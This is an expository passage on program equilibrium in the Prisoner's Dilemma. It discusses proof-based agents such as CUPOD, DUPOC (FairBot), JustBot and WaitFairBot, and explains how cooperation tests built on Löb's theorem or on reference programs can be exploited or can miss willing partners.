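Tolerance is also risky in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the players agree on the best outcome. CUPOD cooperates unless it finds a proof that its partner will defect, which makes it seem friendlier than DUPOC. When the two play each other, CUPOD cooperates and DUPOC defects, so CUPOD gets 0 and DUPOC gets 4. Critch and colleagues used Löb's theorem to prove that two copies of CUPOD defect against each other if their limit on proof length is large enough, because each finds a proof that the other will defect.

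Testing a partner against a trusted program is also unsafe. Barasz and colleagues describe JustBot, which cooperates with any program that cooperates with their FairBot, the program called DUPOC above. Someone could write a program that cooperates with that exact FairBot and defects against everything else. JustBot would cooperate with this program and get 0, while the program would defect and get 4. A certificate that an agent had cooperated with a reference program would have the same weakness if the agent could recognise the reference program.

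Barasz and colleagues describe a family of programs called WaitFairBot that are willing to cooperate, but proving that each successive member will cooperate takes a stronger formal system. They report that any program of the same general type as DUPOC and PrudentBot fails to cooperate with some members of this family if it defects against DefectBot. Such a program protects itself from unconditional defectors but will miss some willing partners, unless the designers of both programs agree in advance on how much reasoning a partner should need.
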